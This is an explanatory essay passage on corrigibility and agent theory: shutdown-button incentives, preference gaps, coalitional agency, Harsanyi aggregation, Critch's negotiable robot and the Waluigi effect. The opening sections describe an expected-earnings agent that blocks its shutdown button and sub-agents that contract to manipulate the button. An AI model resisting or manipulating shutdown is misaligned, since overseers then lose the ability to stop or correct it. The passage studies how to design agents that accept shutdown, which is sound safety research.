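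An agent that maximises its expected earnings blocks the button, because this raises them from $15 to 0.01 × $9 + 0.99 × $19 = $18.90. A POST-agent assumes that its chances of shutting down on each day are the same for both actions. Blocking the button then costs it $1 whichever day it shuts down, so it leaves the button alone. Like an agent with a path-specific objective, it ignores one way its actions can affect the outcome, but its aims can otherwise be as broad as its designers like.

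### Would the gaps last?

Wentworth applied the committee model to this proposal. He imagined one member for each possible time of shutdown, who cares only about lives that end then. These members could make a contract under which the agent would sometimes make sure that someone presses the button and sometimes make sure that nobody does, depending on which member had more to gain. The agent would then be manipulating the button, which the gaps were meant to prevent.

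Petersen replied that Thornley describes a single agent with gaps in its preferences, not a group. Wentworth's objection works only if the agent itself would prefer the contract to what it would otherwise do. Petersen's theorem rules out any contract that would predictably make the agent better off by its own preferences. He accepted that collusion would be a major obstacle to building such an agent out of real sub-agents.

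Thornley has pointed out another weakness, which in 2023 he called a serious limitation. Agents usually have a reason to protect their preferences, just as the steady agent would have given something up to keep its short horizon. But an agent with no preference between two lives loses nothing by its own standards if it later comes to prefer one of them. The strictly myopic agent was in a similar position, because it had no reason to resist a longer horizon.

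The philosopher Timothy L. Williamson argues that agents with gaps will often want to keep them, because filling them would lead to other choices that look bad now. Thornley was not convinced by a short version of this argument, but it does work for the agent in the table. If filling the gap would lead that agent to block the button, it would earn $1 less whichever day it shut down, so it has a reason to keep the gap. It would have no such reason if blocking the button were free, so the gap is least secure where resisting shutdown costs least.

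Training might also remove the gaps in an agent's preferences, whatever the agent prefers. A commenter in a related discussion argued that for any capable agent with incomplete preferences, there could be a similarly powerful one with complete preferences, which would often be simpler. If so, training that favours simple solutions may tend to find the agent without gaps. Thornley acknowledged in 2023 that ordinary training might be an obstacle, and he tries to overcome it with a reward for varied choices. But the agents in the 2025 experiments were too simple to show whether a more capable agent would keep its gaps once it could reason about its own preferences.

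## Can agents be composed of agents at every level?

In the restaurant example, the owners' vetoes made the restaurant turn down two changes that together would have helped both owners. Someone who watched only the restaurant might take it for a partial agent that fails to notice good deals. Near the end of *Partial Agency*, Demski asks whether all partial agents are like this, "bags of full agents keeping each other down". If so, a partial agent would miss some ways of reaching its goal because its members block each other.

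He objected that this makes full agency the basic notion, and his own account of narrow predictors doesn't need any full agents. The free rider wins by giving its best answer to each question, so it is as narrow as the predictor it takes over.

A more ambitious idea is that every agent, narrow or full, is a group of smaller agents. A firm consists of departments, a department consists of employees, and an employee has desires that may conflict. Some researchers hope to find a single mathematical description that fits every level.

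### Requirements for a theory

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, calls the subject "hierarchical agency". In *Hierarchical Agency*, he sets three requirements for a theory of it:

1. The whole and its parts must be the same type of mathematical object. If agents vote and the result is a contract, the theory fails, because a contract is not an agent and can't join a larger group as one.
2. The theory must be able to describe real situations, such as conflicts between levels or a whole that gains agency at the expense of its parts. A firm might hold different beliefs from its staff, for example, and want to make them more loyal.
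3. The objects must represent something like beliefs and goals.

Kulveit thinks Cartesian frames are better at describing actions than beliefs or goals. He sees more promise in active inference because it expresses everything as roughly one type of thing, beliefs. In this theory from neuroscience, an agent acts to make its own predictions come true. He compares the subject today to the study of conflict before game theory, when generals, gamblers and moralists all knew something about conflict but had no shared mathematics.

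Kulveit uses Dennett's intentional stance to decide whether a group is an agent. A commenter on his post suggests a more exact test: a choice shows intent if some combination of beliefs and goals would make it the single best choice. Suppose two players can each show heads, show tails or toss a coin, and both toss. One player may want the coins to match but expect the other to foresee any fixed choice and show the opposite side. Tossing is then that player's best choice, and similar reasoning can explain the other player's toss.

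No goal for the pair explains both tosses. Whatever values the pair puts on the four possible results, tossing gives it the average of those values, and choosing the best result would do at least as well. The pair therefore fails the test, even though each player passes it. If both players had shown heads, the pair would have passed too, because it might have wanted two heads.

### Coalitional agency

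Richard Ngo's version of the programme is about how an agent's goals change as it learns. In *Coalitional agency*, he gives the example of a medieval believer whose main goal is to get into heaven and who later concludes that heaven doesn't exist. The believer could drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps into avoiding torture in this life, but can't keep it unchanged.

Ngo makes three assumptions about how such changes happen. First, an agent's goals behave like sub-agents that understand their situation and look after their own interests. Second, the agent also has a goal of making its goals more systematic, and this goal bargains with the others. Third, outside incentives affect each goal's bargaining position but don't dominate the outcome. Under these assumptions, a simple sub-agent may keep its influence long after others have become much more intelligent, because it secured that influence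 early. Ngo compares this with the influence his childhood goals still have on him.

Ngo calls the picture "speculative and vague" and grants several objections. It is unclear how well whole AI systems understand their situation, and even less clear how well their parts do, especially the smallest ones. Training may also change a network's goals without giving those goals any chance to bargain. And nothing outside the agent enforces agreements between its parts. His tentative answer to the last objection is that an agent that breaks its past self's promises has no reason to expect its future self to keep the promises it makes now.

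In 2025 he also described how a coalition might make decisions. Its members would choose procedures that reward honesty, as when one child cuts a cake and the other picks a slice. The coalition could use a prediction market to settle its beliefs, an auction to choose whose plan to carry out, and a vote to set its values. An agent with a single goal would be a special case in which bargaining has failed. Economists more usually hold that a group of utility maximisers should become another utility maximiser.

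### Harsanyi's theorem

The main support for that view is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that every member of a group maximises expected utility, that they all agree on the probabilities, and that the group also maximises expected utility. Suppose too that whenever all the members prefer one gamble to another, so does the group. The group's utility is then a weighted sum of its members' utilities, apart from a constant:

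U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + …

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) describes a robot, owned by Alice and Bob, that will divide a cake between them. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. If the robot weights Alice's values by w and Bob's by 1 − w, giving her the whole cake is worth 30w, giving it to him is worth 30(1 − w), and splitting it is worth 20. The robot therefore splits the cake if w is between 1/3 and 2/3, and otherwise gives it all to the person with the higher weight.

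A graph of the robot's possible policies shows where the weights come from. Each policy is a point, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. The robot can also choose between policies by lottery, so the points fill a shape with no dents. The best policies are on its outer edge, where neither person can gain unless the other loses. At any point on that edge, a straight line can touch the shape without cutting into it, and the line's slope gives the weights.

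Groups of this type can be nested. If a department gives two employees equal weight, and the firm gives the department a weight of 0.6 and head office 0.4, the firm's utility function gives the employees a weight of 0.3 each and head office 0.4. A group is therefore the same type of object as its members, as Kulveit requires. But the firm's utility function doesn't record which members form a department, so it can't describe a conflict between the department and the firm.

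Ngo's complaint is similar. Once Alice and Bob have merged, nothing protects their separate interests. If each valued cake in proportion to the amount they got, the merged agent would give all of it to the one whose utility had the higher weight. With equal weights, it wouldn't care how to divide the cake. One reply is that, with equal weights, it would give each cake to whoever was cheaper to supply, and both could expect to gain from this. Ngo answers that both would have a reason to lie about the costs, and that either would have a reason to break the deal after learning that they would get no cake.

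### Members who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that the members have the same beliefs. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot's camera and a 10% chance that it will look green, while Bob thinks the reverse. They could tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this bet, compared with 20 from splitting the cake.

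Critch proves that no robot with fixed weights can offer them this. With most weights, the robot would do the same thing whichever colour it saw. With a weight of exactly 1/3 or 2/3, it is indifferent between two options and could choose between them based on the colour, but one person would then never get more than half the cake.

The best policies instead choose the action with the highest value of

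w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂[U₂]

where P₁(observations) is the probability that Alice gave to what the robot has seen so far, and E₁[U₁] is her expected utility by her own beliefs. The other terms are the same for Bob. If both weights start at 0.5 and the cake looks red, Alice's becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. She now has 90% of the total, which is above 2/3, so she gets the cake.

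The robot thus gives more weight to the utility of whoever predicted better. If Alice gave a probability of 60% to each of ten events that happened, and Bob gave 40%, her weight would grow to about 58 times his. A Bayesian predictor shifts weight between hypotheses by the same calculation, but the robot's weights affect what it tries to achieve as well as what it expects. When the members have the same beliefs, their probabilities cancel out, which leaves Harsanyi's formula. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) likewise concludes that Harsanyi's solution is inappropriate when beliefs differ.

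So the group doesn't match any agent that maximises a fixed weighting of its members' utilities, though it does match agents that maximise something stranger. An observer could say that the robot likes feeding Alice when the cake looks red and Bob when it looks green, although neither of them cares about the colour. Critch himself imagines a coin flip. If the coin lands heads, the world works as Alice believes and her utility is the correct one to pursue, and if it lands tails, the same is true of Bob. A robot that tried to pursue the correct utility while learning how the coin had landed would follow the best policy. The group is therefore a single utility maximiser only if we invent a link between facts and values that its members don't believe in.

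Alice and Bob each expect 27, but they can't both be right. If the cake looks red half the time, each of them gets 15 on average, which is less than the 20 from splitting it. Critch assumes they know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice suspects Bob knows something about the camera, his willingness to bet should make her reconsider. The result doesn't specify the starting weights, and a robot that always gave Alice the whole cake would satisfy it. It also gives the members no reason to report their beliefs and utilities honestly.

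### Pooling probability distributions

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) follows active inference and describes an agent by a single probability distribution over outcomes. The agent acts as if it were drawing outcomes at random from this distribution. An agent that likes cats, for example, gives a high probability to stroking one.

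A group combines its members' distributions by logarithmic pooling:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … / Z

where the weights β add up to 1, and Z is whatever number makes the group's probabilities add up to 1. An outcome that one member thinks impossible gets a probability of zero from the group, so every member has a veto. In terms of logarithms, the group's log-probability is a weighted sum of its members' log-probabilities, apart from a constant. This is Harsanyi's formula with log-probabilities as the utilities.

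A member's gain from joining is

average of log Pᵢ(o) under P − average of log Pᵢ(o) under Pᵢ

so a member gains if the group produces outcomes that the member considers more probable, on average, than those it would produce alone.

Suppose two friends with equal weights are choosing dinner. Both usually want pizza, but they disagree about the alternatives:

| | Pizza | Curry | Sushi | Gain from joining |
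|---|---|---|---|---|
| First friend | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.04 |
| Second friend | 90% | 1% | 9% | 0.04 |
| Pair | 93.8% | 3.1% | 3.1% | |

Both friends gain because each largely blocks the other's second choice, and most of the probability those choices lose goes to the pizza they both like. Lee and colleagues prove that groups of any size can have this property if there are at least three outcomes.

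With only two outcomes, a group cannot leave every member better off. If two friends are choosing between pizza and curry, and one gives pizza a probability of 90% and the other 60%, the pair gives it about 79%. The second friend gains 0.08 and the first loses 0.25. The pair's probability always lies between those of its members, so whoever is further from 50% ends up with less of what they favour. Lee and colleagues prove this for two members, but the same reasoning works for any number.

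Linear pooling, in which the group averages its members' probabilities, also can't make every member better off. It amounts to choosing one member by lottery and letting that member decide. When outcomes come from one member's distribution, that member scores them at least as highly on average as anyone else does. A lottery therefore can't raise the members' average welfare above what it would be if each decided alone. In the dinner example with three options, linear pooling would lower each friend's welfare by 0.09.

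Some groups can't benefit all their members under logarithmic pooling either, whatever weights they use. When a group does benefit all its members, they all still benefit after a small enough change to its distribution. Any distribution close to the group's can also be divided into members who all benefit.

### Gains that don't reach the parts

The same formula can also describe a single member as a group. Suppose the first friend has a curry-loving side, which gives curry 66%, pizza 33% and sushi less than 1%, and a pizza-loving side, which gives pizza 98% and the others about 1% or less. Pooling the two sides with equal weights gives exactly the first friend's distribution. If the two sides replace the first friend in the group, splitting the first friend's weight equally, the group's choices don't change. Logarithmic pooling therefore satisfies Kulveit's first requirement.

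Joining the second friend raises the first friend's welfare by 0.04 but lowers the welfare of both sides. The curry-loving side loses 0.56 because curry falls from 66% to 3%, and the pizza-loving side loses 0.23 because the pair has pizza slightly less often than that side would like.

Lee and colleagues prove that such cases exist and give a similar example, in which a person agrees with a group's aims although the person's desire for sleep conflicts with them. So even if every department benefits from belonging to the firm, the employees may not. A theory can also partly meet Kulveit's second requirement, because conflicts between levels appear in the mathematics.

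### Finding "the" sub-agents

The first friend can be divided in many other ways. For any agent with distribution P, choose any first part P₁ you like. If the weights are equal, a second part proportional to

P(o)² / P₁(o)

makes the two pool to exactly P. A fair coin could be a compromise between a part that gives heads 90% and one that gives it 10%, or between parts that give it 99% and 1%. No record of tosses could show which description was right, and of course a coin contains no agents at all.

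Lee and colleagues prove that any agent can be factored in this way into any number of distinct sub-agents. They also show that we can choose some of the sub-agents in advance and still find others to complete the set. Someone who claims to have found a hostile sub-agent in a polite chatbot can therefore always write down a decomposition that contains it, whatever the chatbot does. Requiring every member to gain doesn't single out one decomposition either. If one decomposition meets this requirement, we can change one member very slightly, adjust another to compensate, and every member will still gain.

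This matters for the paper's main application, the "Waluigi effect", which is the observation that training a language model to have a good trait can make the opposite trait easier to bring out. The effect is named after the villainous counterpart of the video game character Luigi. Suppose developers give more weight to a friendly component while keeping the whole model's behaviour nearly the same. Unless they reduce the weight of another component that points in the friendly direction, some opposing component must gain weight to cancel the change. This follows mathematically for any given list of components, but different lists give different opposing components. Lee and colleagues accept that their components need not correspond to any circuit or persona that researchers could identify inside a real model.

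Anyone who claims to have found the real sub-agents therefore needs evidence from inside the system. The Sokoban experiments are an example, because the researchers edited particular routes in the network and saw its behaviour change.

Mathematically, an agent can be divided forever, since each part is another distribution that can be factored again. But a simple chess program that searches through moves and scores the results by a fixed rule has clear beliefs and a clear goal, and seems to be an agent without having agents as parts. Ngo accepts that division stops at some point. His example of a smallest sub-agent is one that has to pick up a cup within about a second. It could score 1 for success, 0 for failure and −10 for knocking the cup over. On this view the basic agents are narrow, so the coalitional programme avoids Demski's objection to building partial agents out of full ones.

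### Are log-probabilities values?

The welfare results depend on treating an agent's log-probabilities as its utilities, though a forecaster who gives rain a 90% chance doesn't usually want it to rain. Lee and colleagues justify treating them this way by pointing out that training a language model raises the log-probability of the text in its training data. But training adjusts the probabilities to fit fixed text, which is the direction Demski found distinctive of prediction. The welfare measure reverses this by keeping the probabilities fixed and counting more probable outcomes as better.

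The assumption is more natural if the distribution describes what an agent does instead of what it expects, as with the friends' choices of dinner. Even then, it is odd that the first friend ever eats sushi, because someone who really had these utilities would have pizza every night. That would raise the friend's average welfare by 0.25, about six times as much as joining the other friend does. Part of the apparent benefit of cooperation may only come from choosing one's favourite more often.

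The impossibility result for two outcomes also no longer holds if we separate beliefs from values. Suppose one member assigns outcome A a probability of 90% but prefers B, and another assigns B 90% but prefers A. Pooling their beliefs with equal weights gives each outcome 50%, so the probability of each member's preferred outcome rises from 10% in its own estimate to 50% in the pool. Lee and colleagues use this kind of construction to show that everyone can gain when welfare is independent of probability. Whether a coalition can satisfy all its members may therefore depend less on the number of outcomes than on what we assume the members want.

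### Rule by one member

One objection to Ngo's programme is that a true coalition wouldn't last. Its members could choose a leader at random and obey it from then on, which would make the whole an ordinary utility maximiser. Selection might have much the same effect by turning the members into specialised parts. The Portuguese man o' war, for example, is a colony of small organisms that can't survive alone and work together so closely that most people mistake it for a single jellyfish.

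Ngo replies that choosing a leader at random is very wasteful. The cake example supports him, because a lottery for the whole cake is worth 15 to each person and splitting it is worth 20. But if a whole cake were worth exactly twice as much as half, the lottery would be worth as much on average as splitting it.

He accepts that coalitions are unstable, just as countries often fall into dictatorship, but he thinks those countries tend to lose out to countries that don't. This comparison is weak evidence about minds, and even among countries, democracies have been powerful for only a few centuries.

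One member can also end up controlling a coalition without any waste. In Critch's result, members who disagree about the facts do best, by their own beliefs, if they bet their influence on their predictions. Ngo reads this as support for coalitions that use prediction markets. But after the ten events in the earlier example, Alice's utility counts 58 times as much as Bob's, so the robot will nearly always do what she wants. Bob agreed to the bet because he expected to win. Once he has lost, he has a strong incentive to break the agreement, as the chef does once the restaurant has its oven.

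Ngo also argues that a coalition copes better than a single ruler with the limits of its own planning. One part of an agent may devise a clever plan that another part can't follow in detail but recognises as a sort that usually fails. If a single ruler had silenced the second part, nothing would stop the plan. He expects this advantage to disappear only for agents that can plan in the real world as precisely as the best chess programs plan in chess. Critics of the programme answer that an agent can keep several conflicting models of the world without letting them compete for control. In the actor-critic design, for example, the critic's estimates can count against an action even though the critic has no preference about which action the program takes.
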